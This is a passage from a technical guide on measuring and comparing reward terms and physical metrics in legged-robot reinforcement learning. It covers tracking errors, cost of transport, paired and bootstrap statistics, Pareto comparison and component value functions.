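$$\sqrt{-\sigma \ln \bar r} \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}[e^2]}.$$

The error recovered from an average score is therefore never larger than the true RMS error over the same steps, and it can be much smaller.

The score is also most sensitive to changes in error near $\sqrt{\sigma/2}$, about 0.35 m/s here. Halving an error of 0.1 m/s only raises the score from 0.96 to 0.99, so a real improvement late in training can be almost invisible in the log. Increasing the error from 1 m/s to 2 m/s only lowers the score from about 0.02 to nearly 0.

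Anyone who inverts a score needs the exact formula, because conventions differ. Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab.envs.mdp.rewards* divides by the square of a parameter called `std`, so a `std` of 0.5 is a $\sigma$ of 0.25. *Bridging the Gap* (2026), which trains several robots made by Unitree, writes the same formula with $\sigma = 0.5$ and squares it. *FT-WBC* (2026), on legged robots that also manipulate objects, squares a $\sigma$ of 0.25 for linear velocity but does not square the corresponding parameter for turning. *Around the World* (2026) uses an unsquared 0.005 for a 270-gram quadruped. *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions* (Escontrela, Peng and colleagues, 2022) doesn't square the error.

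| Linear tracking formula | Score at an error of 0.1 m/s | Steady error that scores 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $\exp(-e^2/0.25)$, as in *Bridging the Gap* | 0.96 | 0.42 m/s |
| $\exp(-e^2/0.25^2)$, as in *FT-WBC* | 0.85 | 0.21 m/s |
| $\exp(-e^2/0.005)$, as in *Around the World* | 0.14 | 0.06 m/s |
| $\exp(-\lvert e \rvert)$, as in Escontrela and colleagues | 0.90 | 0.69 m/s |

### Speed errors, falls and successes

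Logging the error itself is simpler. *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (Choi, Kim and Kim, 2026) reports a mean absolute error of 0.085 m/s for a Unitree G1 humanoid commanded to walk at 1 m/s in simulation. *LoComposition* (Kordos, Franz and colleagues, 2026) trains the four-legged Unitree Go2 on rough terrain and reports RMS errors of 0.19 m/s for the main policy and 0.54 m/s for a version without terrain perception. RMS error weights large misses more heavily than mean absolute error does, so the G1 and Go2 figures aren't directly comparable.

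Velocity error depends on where the velocity is measured. A salamander robot bends its body from side to side as it walks, so a sensor on one segment picks up an oscillation even when the robot as a whole moves steadily. *Learning Whole-Body Control for a Salamander Robot* (2026) tracks the velocity of the centre of mass for this reason. The error also depends on whether velocity is averaged before or after it is compared with the command. *Feedback-Modulated Harmonic Policies for Quadruped Locomotion* (Jia, Roche and How, 2026) trains several controllers on the squared difference between the command and the average speed over most of a run. With a command of 1 m/s, a robot that lurches between 0.5 and 1.5 m/s would receive no penalty under that term if its speed averaged 1 m/s.

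Speed figures also need a fall rate beside them. Jia and colleagues ran each simulated policy eight times and took the median speed of the runs that did not end in a fall. At a command of 4 m/s, one policy reached 3.87 m/s but fell in two of the eight runs. A version trained with randomised physics reached only 2.86 m/s but never fell. The first policy would look better on speed alone, because the median excludes its two falls. Eight runs are also few, since a policy that falls in 31% of runs would still complete eight independent runs without a fall about 5% of the time.

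Survival has the opposite weakness, since a motionless robot scores perfectly. Choi and colleagues therefore measure a "stuck rate", the share of episodes in which the robot fails to make progress. In their push tests, nearly every policy stayed up, so they did not use survival to compare policies there.

Task success scores each trial as yes or no, so the success rate depends on the criterion and the test set. Olsen, Pettersen and Alexis (2025), in *Towards Quadrupedal Jumping and Walking for Dynamic Locomotion using Reinforcement Learning*, count a jump as successful if it comes within 0.1 m of its target. In 200 simulated vertical jumps with targets from 0.5 to 1.2 m, the success rate was 91% overall and 100% for targets up to 1.1 m. The 91% mostly reflects how many test targets lay at the limit of the motors' torque. Because an error of 9 cm counts the same as one of 1 cm, Olsen and colleagues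 also report the mean error, which was 4 cm.

### Torque, power and cost of transport

Squared torque is a rough guide to how much the motors heat up. If twelve joints each apply 8 N·m, the sum of squares is 768 (N·m)². *Bridging the Gap* uses a weight of −0.0002 for the Go2, which makes the penalty about −0.15 before any scaling by the step length. One joint applying 27.7 N·m while the other eleven are idle gives the same penalty, although that torque exceeds the 20 N·m limit that Kordos and colleagues set for the robot. Because the sum doesn't show peaks, the largest torque on any joint is worth logging separately.

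Mechanical power is positive when a motor drives a joint and negative when the motor brakes it. Researchers treat the negative part in three ways, which give considerably different results for the same gait. Choi and colleagues found 0.327 of positive work and 0.121 of negative work for their baseline humanoid at 1 m/s, after dividing by weight and speed. Adding the absolute values, as they and Kordos and colleagues do, gives 0.449. Counting only the positive part, as Escontrela and colleagues do, gives 0.327. Subtracting the braking work from the driving work gives 0.206, which would be appropriate only if the motors recovered all the braking energy.

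These figures are *costs of transport*, the energy used divided by weight times distance:

$$\text{CoT} = \frac{E}{m g d}.$$

The ratio has no units, so it allows comparisons between robots of different sizes if energy is defined the same way for each. It has three weaknesses.

It becomes very large when a robot barely moves, so Choi and colleagues drop episodes in which the robot travels less than 0.5 m. They count failures to progress in the stuck rate. Without the stuck rate, dropping those episodes would make a policy that often gets stuck look better than it is.

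It also varies with speed, so a policy that walks more slowly than commanded may look better or worse than it is. Choi and colleagues group episodes by the robot's actual speed and compare policies within each speed band. One of their policies walked more slowly than the baseline, and this correction raised its measured saving from 8.0% to 11.7%.

Mechanical energy differs from battery energy. A robot that holds a deep crouch does no mechanical work but still draws current. In training, Jia and colleagues penalise positive mechanical power plus 0.3 watts per squared newton-metre of joint torque. Twelve joints that each hold 8 N·m without moving would register 230 W on that measure and zero mechanical power. The team also measured the battery draw of their real Go2 to see how the penalty relates to electrical consumption.

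### Smoothness, feet and posture

Joint acceleration rises when a robot shakes or its feet slam into the ground. Its squared values are so large that designers use tiny weights. Kordos and colleagues set a limit of 800 rad/s² per joint. One joint at that limit adds 640,000 to the sum of squares, which becomes −0.16 after multiplying by a typical weight of −0.00000025. A few impacts can dominate the average, so the same average penalty may come from constant trembling or from an otherwise smooth gait with hard landings.

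Action rate measures changes in what the policy requests, and its unit depends on how the controller scales actions. On the jumping robot of Olsen and colleagues, a change of 0.1 in one action moves a joint target by 6 degrees under the walking policy and, for most of the motors, by 9 degrees under the jumping policies. Each request also passes through a safety filter before reaching the motors. The action rate doesn't measure the filter's changes, so Olsen and colleagues separately penalise the difference between requested and filtered targets.

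Foot slip is the speed of a foot while it touches the ground. It should be close to zero when the foot grips, and it rises when the robot drags its feet. A robot that spends more time in the air slips less for that reason alone, so slip is easier to interpret alongside the share of time each foot is on the ground.

Air-time terms encourage full steps instead of shuffling, but their thresholds vary. *Around the World* counts only the time beyond 0.5 seconds. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) subtracts 0.175 seconds from each foot's air time, so steps shorter than that reduce the reward. A step of 0.3 seconds therefore earns nothing under the first formula and 0.125 under the second, before weighting. Neither formula measures how high the foot rises or whether the robot advances, and a robot can accumulate air time by holding up one leg.

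Isaac Lab measures body orientation by summing the squares of the two components of gravity that are zero when the body is level. For a tilt of angle $\theta$, this sum equals $\sin^2\theta$: 0.01 at about 6 degrees, 0.25 at 30 degrees and 1 when the robot lies on its side. It returns to 0 when the robot is upside down. Most training set-ups end the episode before that happens, but in a task where the robot must get up after a fall, a robot on its back would score the same as a level one. An upright robot may also have good reason to tilt, for example on a slope.

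### Logging metrics that carry no reward

Each measure has gaps, so engineers log several as diagnostic metrics, including quantities the reward leaves out. mjlab's *Metrics* defines a metric as a function that returns one number per robot per step, like a reward function. The results appear in the log under `Episode_Metrics/`, next to the `Episode_Reward/` entries.

mjlab offers two ways to reduce an episode to one number. The default, "mean", divides the sum by the number of steps that robot took. The alternative, "last", keeps only the value from the final step, which suits yes-or-no outcomes. Suppose a robot has to get up from the floor and manages it 18 seconds into a 20-second episode (invented numbers). The mean of "is standing" is 0.1 and the last value is 1. If the robot instead stands for 18 seconds and then collapses, the mean is 0.9 and the last value is 0.

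Neither option directly reports a peak, but a metric in mjlab can store values during an episode, so an engineer could keep the highest torque so far and log it with "last". For an RMS error, the metric should be the squared error, with the square root taken after averaging.

Physical measures matter most when two policies have different rewards, because comparing total reward would mostly reflect the difference between the reward formulas. Kordos and colleagues compare policies with deliberately different objectives by applying the same limits on torque, joint speed, acceleration, action rate and tilt to every policy and counting how often each policy exceeds them.

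### Energy use and the choice of gait

Physical measures can reveal a lot about a short reward. In *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021) trained a Unitree A1 quadruped with a survival bonus and penalties for energy use and for deviating from a target speed. They trained one policy for each of three target speeds and did not specify a gait. The robot walked at 0.375 m/s, trotted at 0.9 m/s and bounced at 1.5 m/s.

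They compared the policies with model predictive control, a method that plans the robot's forces from a physical model and, in this case, follows a preset gait. The simulation results were:

| Target speed and gait | Learned: speed (m/s) | Learned: energy per metre | Planned: speed (m/s) | Planned: energy per metre |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.375 m/s, walk | 0.353 | 30.7 | 0.360 | 87.0 |
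| 0.9 m/s, trot | 0.970 | 41.2 | 0.953 | 77.2 |
| 1.5 m/s, bounce | 1.439 | 90.7 | 1.482 | 93.9 |

The learned policy used 65% less energy than the planner for walking and 47% less for trotting, but only 3% less for bouncing, where it was also slightly slower. The planner was not designed to save energy, so the comparison doesn't show how close the learned gaits are to the lowest possible energy use. If the energy figures are in joules, the 12-kilogram robot's cost of transport is about 0.26 when walking and 0.77 when bouncing.

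Fu and colleagues also plotted quantities that other designers often penalise, including torque, foot slip and joint speed. All of them fell during training, although none was in the reward. Without the energy term, the policies tapped their feet at high frequency. But the energy term was not enough by itself, because on flat ground without small bumps, every training run produced an unnatural, unstable gait.

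The robot first learned to stand still and only later to walk, which makes sense given the reward. A motionless robot's speed-error penalty and survival bonus are both 20 times the target speed, so they cancel. Standing still therefore earns about zero, which is better than flailing and worse than walking.

On the real robot, the average speeds were 0.396, 0.914 and 1.714 m/s. Fu and colleagues say that these closely match the targets, but the last is 14% too fast. They also compared the robot's gaits with those of animals using the Froude number, $v^2/gh$, where $h$ is hip height. The robot's values of 0.059, 0.316 and 1.110 are close to those at which sheep change gait (0.05, 0.30 and 1.10). Since $h$ is nearly fixed, these values depend almost entirely on the speeds the researchers chose, so the interesting finding is which gait appeared at each speed.

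### Motion priors

Escontrela and colleagues instead tried to get natural movement with an *adversarial motion prior*, a reward from a second neural network that learns to distinguish the robot's movements from recorded ones. They used a 4.5-second recording of a German Shepherd, and the policy earned more "style reward" the more its movements resembled the dog's. Physical measures are especially useful with such a reward because it has no physical unit, and the same score may mean different things at different times as the network changes during training.

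The researchers compared this motion prior with a hand-designed reward that had 13 style terms, and with a reward for tracking alone. Each cell gives the average speed in m/s and then the cost of transport, in simulation:

| Commanded speed | Motion prior | Hand-designed terms | Tracking only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 m/s | 0.36; 1.07 | 0.41; 1.54 | 0.42; 14.03 |
| 0.8 m/s | 0.77; 0.93 | 0.88; 1.37 | 0.82; 8.00 |
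| 1.2 m/s | 1.11; 1.02 | 1.28; 1.40 | 1.22; 6.05 |
| 1.6 m/s | 1.52; 1.12 | 1.67; 1.41 | 1.61; 5.18 |

The tracking-only policy was within 0.02 m/s of every commanded speed, so it would look excellent in a log of tracking reward. But it moved by vibrating its legs violently, and the researchers considered it too dangerous to run on a real robot. The policy trained with the motion prior used 21% to 32% less energy than the one trained with hand-designed terms. It was also slower at every command, by up to 0.17 m/s, but the lower speed probably doesn't explain the energy saving, because the hand-designed policy's energy use barely changed between 0.8 and 1.6 m/s.

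Choi and colleagues later tested a motion prior on the G1 humanoid. It reduced the speed-matched cost of transport by 11.7%, but energy figures alone would not show that velocity error more than doubled, from 0.110 to 0.256 m/s, or that the stuck rate rose from almost zero to 16%.

### Reward terms beside hardware measurements

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 publish their reward terms together with measurements on real robots, though some of this evidence is thin. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* lists its terms and weights and plots its policy's speed tracking alongside that of Unitree's controller. Olsen and colleagues report RMS errors on the real robot of 0.17 m/s forwards, 0.05 m/s sideways and 0.12 rad/s in turning. The forward error is not small, since commands in their walking tests only went up to 0.8 m/s.

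Kordos and colleagues go further, because they remove parts of the training set-up one at a time. Their full method rewards speed tracking, penalises mechanical power, and discourages violations of the operating limits by discounting the reward that follows them. They compare it with a conventional reward that has many weighted terms. The simulation averages are:

| Policy | RMS speed error (m/s) | Terrain level | Cost of transport | Limit violations |
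| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conventional reward | 0.22 | 3.0 | 0.64 | 13.3% |
| Full method | 0.19 | 3.11 | 0.28 | 0.50% |
| Without power penalty | 0.17 | 3.72 | 1.18 | 0.86% |
| Without limits | 0.35 | 2.5 | 1.53 | 53.4% |

The policy without limits had the highest cost of transport in the table, although its reward penalised power. According to Kordos and colleagues, it exploited inaccuracies in the simulator. A power penalty in the reward therefore does not guarantee an energy-efficient robot.

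In simulation, the policy without the power penalty tracked speed best and climbed the hardest terrain. On the real Go2 it failed all five attempts at a course with two steps and a ramp, while the full method succeeded in four of five. The researchers suggest that its gait caused the failures, because it had no foot on the ground 22% to 26% of the time and so depended on precise timing. A further simulation supports this explanation: adding a 20-millisecond control delay raised the policy's speed error from 0.17 to 0.47 m/s, and the full method's from 0.19 to 0.26 m/s.

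Hardware energy figures are less certain than simulated ones. Kordos and colleagues measured a cost of transport of 0.73 for the full method on flat ground, much higher than in simulation. They use the hardware figures only for relative comparisons because the torque and speed estimates are noisy. Choi and colleagues had to reconstruct the distance their humanoid walked from its joint angles and motion sensor. On simulated data, this procedure recovered 91% to 100% of the true distance, so it can overstate the cost of transport by up to about 10%. Their training method, which tilts gravity early on to help the robot walk, lowered the measured cost of transport for forward walking by 4.5% on its own, which is within the variation between trials, and by 16.3% when both policies being compared also used a motion prior. They tested one trained policy per condition, with two to six walks in each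 direction.

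## Comparing two policies term by term

An engineer who changes a reward and retrains has two policies and two training logs. The logs are a poor basis for comparing the policies because each log averages over many versions of its policy, acting with exploration noise on whatever terrain the curriculum had reached. A fair comparison needs a separate evaluation in which only the policy differs.

### Setting up the evaluation

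1. Freeze both policies, along with any running averages that the code uses to normalise observations. Pick the checkpoint by the same rule for both.
2. Turn off exploration noise, so that each policy takes the action at the centre of its distribution.
3. Draw up a list of test episodes in advance, each with its own terrain, command, starting pose, payload and pushes, and run both policies on every one.
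4. Score both policies with the same reward code, weights and parameters. Leave the total unclipped, and record the unweighted terms and the physical measures as well.
5. For each episode and each term, subtract the old policy's value from the new policy's, then average the differences.
6. Divide by the weights to get back to physical units.

The rule for picking checkpoints can determine which policy scores higher. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) re-examined a benchmark of 26 Atari games on which some papers had reported the maximum over several evaluations instead of the score at the end of training. When they scored an older algorithm, DER, the same way as a newer one, CURL, DER came out far above CURL's published results, although CURL had appeared to be better.

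Testing both policies on the same list of episodes is safer than giving them the same random seed. With a shared seed, if one robot falls early, its simulation draws a new starting pose early too, and from then on the two simulations use the same random numbers for different things. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem in training. Two networks of different sizes need different numbers of random draws to initialise, so agents that nominally share seed 0 start in different places. The paper suggests separate random streams for the agent and the environment.

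Even then, some GPU computations give slightly different results each time, as Agarwal and colleagues note. Comparing two runs of the old policy first is useful, because any difference between them is noise.

### Two policies with the same total

The following numbers are invented. They are in reward per second of walking, so an early fall doesn't shrink the penalties.

| Term | Old | New | Change |
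| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speed tracking | 0.80 | 0.86 | +0.06 |
| Turn tracking | 0.40 | 0.41 | +0.01 |
| Torque | −0.10 | −0.16 | −0.06 |
| Action rate | −0.05 | −0.09 | −0.04 |
| Air time | −0.02 | +0.01 | +0.03 |
| Total | 1.03 | 1.03 | 0.00 |

The total reward is unchanged, but the new policy tracks its commands better and uses more torque. At a torque weight of −0.0001, the torque entries correspond to an increase in summed squared torque from 1,000 to 1,600 (N·m)². For a robot with twelve joints, the root-mean-square torque per joint rose by 26%, from 9.1 to 11.5 N·m, and the heating that depends on squared torque rose by 60%. The action-rate penalty grew by 80%, so the motor commands are jerkier. The air-time entry changed sign. Under the usual formula, this means the average step was shorter than the threshold and is now slightly longer.

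Dividing the change in a term by its weight works for torque because the term is proportional to the quantity of interest. A tracking score is an exponential of the error, so the engineer has to convert each policy's score to an error separately. If the weight is 1 and the formula is $\exp(-e^2/0.25)$, the scores of 0.80 and 0.86 correspond to steady errors of 0.24 and 0.19 m/s. These are only lower bounds on the root-mean-square errors, so a directly logged speed error is better evidence that tracking improved.

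### Pairing the episodes

Some of the change in each term is luck. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the torque entries came from just four episodes:

| Episode | Old | New | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flat, slow | −0.06 | −0.11 | −0.05 |
| Flat, fast | −0.08 | −0.15 | −0.07 |
| Slope | −0.10 | −0.15 | −0.05 |
| Stairs | −0.16 | −0.23 | −0.07 |
| Mean | −0.10 | −0.16 | −0.06 |

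If we treat the two columns as unrelated samples, the 95% confidence interval for the change is −0.06 ± 0.08, which includes zero. Most of that uncertainty comes from stairs being harder than flat ground, which has nothing to do with the policies. Subtracting the columns row by row removes this variation, and the interval from the four differences is −0.06 ± 0.02.

For $n$ episodes, with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ for both policies and a correlation $\rho$ between their results on the same episode, the variance of the average difference is

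$$\frac{2\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{n}.$$

Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, expresses the benefit of pairing as an effective sample size. Paired runs give the same precision as $1/(1-\rho)$ times as many independent runs, where $\rho$ is the correlation between paired results, so a correlation of 0.9 gives a tenfold increase. Sharma tested this in an economic simulation in which a government learns a tax policy, with or without a universal basic income, using the same 22 seeds for both conditions. The basic income changed the Gini coefficient of wealth, a measure of inequality, by −0.039, with a paired interval from −0.052 to −0.027. Treating the same runs as independent widened the interval to between −0.097 and 0.018.

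Pairing doesn't make the estimate more precise when the two policies' results are uncorrelated, and it makes the estimate less precise when they are negatively correlated. Results from frozen policies on the same terrain will usually be positively correlated, but they may not be if one policy is good on stairs and bad on flat ground and the other is the reverse. The correlation can also differ between terms, so it's worth computing for each one.

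Patterson and colleagues recommend reporting a confidence interval for the difference between two algorithms. Many papers instead show a separate interval for each algorithm and check whether they overlap, which misses some real differences. The interval for the difference also shows how large the effect is, which matters because with enough episodes even a negligible change of 0.001 in the torque term will be statistically significant.

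### Episodes and training runs

More episodes make it clearer how these two policies differ, but they don't show that the reward change caused the difference, because retraining with the old reward and a new random seed would also have produced a different policy.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained a simulated running robot, HalfCheetah, ten times with the same algorithm and settings, changing only the seed. They divided the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves looked like those of different algorithms, and a t-test averaged over training gave $p = 0.0016$. There are 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five, so some will look striking by chance. But a researcher who compares two algorithms using five runs of each has only one pair of groups, and can't tell whether a striking difference between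 them is due to chance.

With $K$ training runs per reward and $n$ test episodes per run, the variance of a term's average is

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{episode}}^2}{K n}.$$

Adding episodes to each run reduces only the error from variation between episodes. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.03 between runs and 0.10 between episodes (invented numbers). Five runs with 100 episodes each give a standard error of 0.014. Raising that to 10,000 episodes per run only lowers it to 0.013, but spreading the original 500 episodes over 20 runs lowers it to 0.008.

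The number of runs needed grows with the inverse square of the effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\Delta$ at the 5% level, each group needs about

$$K \approx 15.7\,\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{\Delta^2}$$

runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from reinforcement-learning post-training (further training of an already trained model), measured a standard deviation of about 0.05 between seeds. At that level, a gain of 5 percentage points needs 16 seeds per group, 3 points needs 44, and 2 points needs 99.

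Few robotics papers come close to that. Agarwal and colleagues found in 2021 that 3 to 10 runs were typical in deep reinforcement learning. Faster simulators have since made more runs practical. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) chose the number of seeds for *CRAX*, a benchmark for safe control, by measuring how the confidence intervals narrowed as they added seeds. The intervals narrowed quickly up to five seeds and slowly after that, so they used ten, with 128 test episodes for each final policy.

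Researchers have disagreed about whether to pair training runs as well as test episodes. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) treats runs of different algorithms as unpaired. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) trains all its variants with the same 50 seeds and averages the differences between runs with the same seed. For legged robots, pairing training runs probably helps less than pairing test episodes. A small change in the reward changes the first update, after which the two policies collect different data and the shared seed may soon stop mattering.

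### Intervals for a dozen terms at once

Textbook intervals assume roughly bell-shaped data, a poor fit for a term that is usually near zero and occasionally enormous. A *bootstrap* interval doesn't require that assumption. With ten runs per reward, the engineer draws ten runs at random from each group with replacement, so some can appear more than once and others not at all, and computes the change in each term. The engineer repeats this several thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

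The engineer should resample whole runs, because resampling a pool of episodes as if each came from its own training run ignores the variation between runs and gives intervals that are much too narrow. Resampling whole runs also keeps the terms together, so the changes in the terms add up to the change in the total in every resample. If the runs are paired, the engineer resamples pairs.

Bootstrap confidence intervals are unreliable for very small experiments. Agarwal and colleagues checked them against 200 runs of one algorithm and found that they were too narrow with three runs, which allow only ten distinct resamples.

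A breakdown also creates many chances to be wrong. If a reward has 12 terms, the terms are independent, and nothing has really changed, the chance that at least one of them passes a 5% test is

$$1 - 0.95^{12} \approx 0.46.$$

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. Each term then gets a 99.6% interval, which is nearly 50% wider, and returning it to its original width takes about twice as many runs. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also suggests controlling the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of reported changes that are false. This is less strict and suits an engineer who wants a list of possible changes to investigate.

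Reward terms aren't independent. Torque, power and joint acceleration tend to rise together, so the chance of a false alarm is usually below 46%, but false alarms come in groups. If all three penalties get worse, that is closer to one piece of evidence than three. The Bonferroni correction is still valid but stricter than necessary. An alternative is to name two or three terms in advance as the ones that matter, treat the rest as exploratory, and check any surprise on fresh seeds.

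Trials on a real robot are expensive, so engineers often want to check the results after each one and stop when the difference seems clear. With an ordinary test, each check adds to the chance of a false positive. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) introduced a test that accounts for repeated checks when comparing success rates. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extended the idea to any measure with known limits, including episode reward and smoothness.

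Their method keeps a running evidence score that starts at 1. After each pair of trials, with results $r_0$ for the old policy and $r_1$ for the new one, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1, it multiplies the score by

$$1 + \xi\,(r_1 - r_0),$$

where $\xi$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the method chooses from the earlier trials. If the new policy is no better, the score doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The engineer can therefore stop as soon as it gets there. If $\xi$ were 1 and the new policy were better by 0.3 in every trial, this would take 12 pairs of trials, and with a lead of 0.06 it would take 52. On data from robot manipulation, Snyder and colleagues needed up to 70% fewer trials than with tests that fix the number in advance. The guarantee covers two particular policies and one measure, so the method needs a further correction for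 12 terms and doesn't address variation between training runs.

### Splitting by terrain and command

The average gain of 0.06 in speed tracking could conceal a loss. Here is one invented way it might break down:

| Terrain | Share of episodes | Old | New |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flat | 50% | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| Slopes | 25% | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Stairs | 25% | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| All | 100% | 0.80 | 0.86 |

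The new policy is worse on stairs, so a customer whose building has stairs may prefer the old one. The overall figure also depends on the mix of test episodes. If 70% of them were on stairs and the rest were split equally between flat ground and slopes, the old policy would have the higher overall figure, 0.725 compared with 0.70.

Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026) describe a real case in *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*. The trade-off is the reverse of the one in the worked example, with less torque and, in places, worse tracking. Their Unitree Go2 tended to overheat long before its battery ran out. They added a penalty on the temperatures the hottest motors would eventually reach if the current gait continued, and they dropped three older terms, two for power and one for body height. For each reward, they did five training runs, took five checkpoints from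 each, and tested every checkpoint 100 times on each combination of five difficult terrains and three payloads.

The new penalty had mixed effects across terrains, although the pooled survival rate, at least 99.7% under every reward, suggested no drawback. With the new penalty, robots ended up 20.2% closer to where they should have been on uphill slopes than with the baseline, but their velocity error on stairs was 18% to 19% higher, an increase of only 0.02 to 0.03 m/s at a command of 0.8 m/s. Adding a squared-torque penalty to the baseline reward raised the error on stairs by about as much, so Ségas and colleagues suggest that the increase comes with lower torque in general.

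The loss looks worth accepting because, when carrying 5 kg at 1 m/s, the real robot walked for 174 minutes with the new policy and 19 with the baseline, and its power draw fell from 244 to 142 watts. Each policy had only one walk, but the room was 4 °C warmer for the new policy, which should have put it at a disadvantage. The simulated error bars call for more caution because they come from 25 checkpoints per reward, and the five checkpoints from each run share most of their training. The evidence is therefore closer to five independent results than to 25.

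Ségas and colleagues computed the tracking errors only for robots that survived. There were too few falls for this to matter much, but such averages, like the median speeds of Jia and colleagues, can make a policy that falls more often look better than it is. Comparing the policies only on episodes that both completed, and reporting the falls separately, removes this advantage. *Keeping Jerk in Check* (2026) splits its results by terrain and difficulty. On the hardest levels, its policy stays upright where others fall but doesn't always follow the command most closely.

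Commands can be split more finely than terrains. *Learning Terrain-Specialized Policies for Adaptive Locomotion in Challenging Environments* (2025) tests each policy on a grid of 41 forward speeds by 41 turning speeds, or 1,681 combinations, with five trials each. Such a grid works well as a map on which an engineer can look for whole regions where the new policy does worse. Testing each combination separately works badly, because at the 5% level about 84 of the 1,681 tests would raise a false alarm if nothing had changed. Even comparing 12 terms on five terrains takes 60 tests, of which three would be expected to raise false alarms.

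### Different weights and Pareto comparison

If two policies were trained with different weights, neither their logged totals nor their per-term entries are comparable. Suppose the engineer doubles the torque weight to −0.0002, retrains, and gets a policy whose summed squared torque is 700 instead of 1,000 (invented numbers). The logged torque entry goes from −0.10 to −0.14, although the robot uses less torque. With the old weight, the new policy's entry would be −0.07. Parameters inside the terms, such as the width of the tracking exponential or the air-time threshold, must also match.

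The choice of common weights can still determine which policy scores higher. In the tied example, halving the torque weight would give the new policy 1.11 and the old one 1.08, while doubling it would give 0.87 and 0.93. Reporting the weight at which the ranking flips is often more useful. Here that is the current weight, −0.0001, so the new policy is preferable to anyone who thinks torque matters less than the current reward implies.

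*Pareto comparison* avoids choosing weights. One policy *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every term and better on at least one. It then scores at least as high whatever the weights, as long as their signs stay the same. Neither policy in the tied example dominates the other. Policies that no other policy dominates form the *Pareto front*, the set of trade-offs worth considering.

Dominance becomes rare as the number of terms grows. If each term were equally likely to favour either policy, independently of the rest, one of the two would dominate with probability $2^{1-m}$ for $m$ terms, which is 6% for five terms and 0.05% for twelve. *AMOR* (2025) trains a character-control policy that takes the weights of seven reward objectives as input, and all 8,192 points the paper plots are on the Pareto front. With that many objectives, being undominated is very weak evidence that a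 policy is good.

Grouping the terms makes the comparison informative again. *Transporting Unsecured Stacked Payloads with a Quadrupedal Robot via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sorts its reward terms into two groups, one for moving and one for keeping the payload on the robot's back. It evaluates one adjustable policy at 21 settings of the balance between the groups, with 50 trials per setting on each terrain and difficulty level. It compares undiscounted returns computed from unnormalised rewards, and rescales returns from episodes longer than 10 seconds so that slow policies don't collect extra reward. Settings that give the payload group a weight of at least 0.4 form the Pareto front, and four policies trained separately with fixed weights lie close to part of it. Below 0.4, the robot often drops its payload, which ends the episode early.

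When two policies come from different weights, it also helps to score each of them under both sets. Write $R_i$ for the unweighted return of term $i$. If each policy were the best possible one for its own weights, then neither could lose to the other under those weights, and adding the two inequalities gives

$$\sum_i (w_i^{\text{new}} - w_i^{\text{old}})\,(R_i^{\text{new}} - R_i^{\text{old}}) \ge 0.$$

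If training found the best policy for each set of weights, making only the torque penalty heavier could not increase the return of squared torque. Real training doesn't find the best possible policy, so this return sometimes does increase. When it does, the old policy scores higher than the new one under the new weights, or the new policy scores higher than the old one under the old weights, so at least one training run missed a better policy. If the returns use the same discounting as training and nothing clipped the reward, the engineer should train more seeds before concluding anything about the weight.

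## Which reward terms drive individual decisions

A term-by-term comparison shows how two policies differ on average, but engineers also want to explain single decisions, such as why a robot slowed down in front of a step. Episode totals can't explain a single decision because they add up rewards from hundreds of actions, and the largest total may belong to a term that hardly depends on what the robot does. The rewards at the moment of the decision don't help much either. Slowing down immediately reduces the robot's forward reward, and no log records the fall that it may have prevented.

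What matters is how much of each term the policy would go on to collect after each action it could take. Here are invented predictions for the robot at the step, in weighted and discounted reward:

| Term | Keep going | Slow down | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Survival | 80 | 88 | +8 |
| Forward | 160 | 156 | −4 |
| Control | −40 | −39 | +1 |
| Total | 200 | 205 | +5 |

The forward-motion term is the largest in both columns, but it counts against slowing down. The robot slows down mainly because doing so makes it less likely to fall.

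### Component value functions

Each entry in the table is a weight times the output of a *component value function*, a prediction of the future discounted sum of one reward term under the current policy. For term $i$, after action $a$ in state $s$, it is

$$Q_i^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_{i,t} \,\Big|\, s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\Big].$$

The policy $\pi$ chooses every action after the first. The identity for expected returns still holds when the expectation starts from a chosen state and action, so the predicted value of the total reward is

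$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \sum_i w_i\, Q_i^\pi(s,a).$$

Many algorithms already learn $Q^\pi$, the value of each action, and use it to choose among them. Splitting $Q^\pi$ by reward term only requires learning one prediction per term instead of a single prediction of the total.

Every $Q_i$ in the sum has to refer to the same policy, and some learning algorithms break this condition. After the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$ and arrives in state $s'$, the algorithm moves its prediction for $(s,a)$ towards a target,

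$$y_i = r_i + \gamma\, Q_i(s', a').$$

The algorithm uses a prediction for the next state, so it doesn't have to wait until the episode ends. But the target needs a next action $a'$, and the choice of $a'$ determines which policy the prediction describes.

### Values that assume different futures

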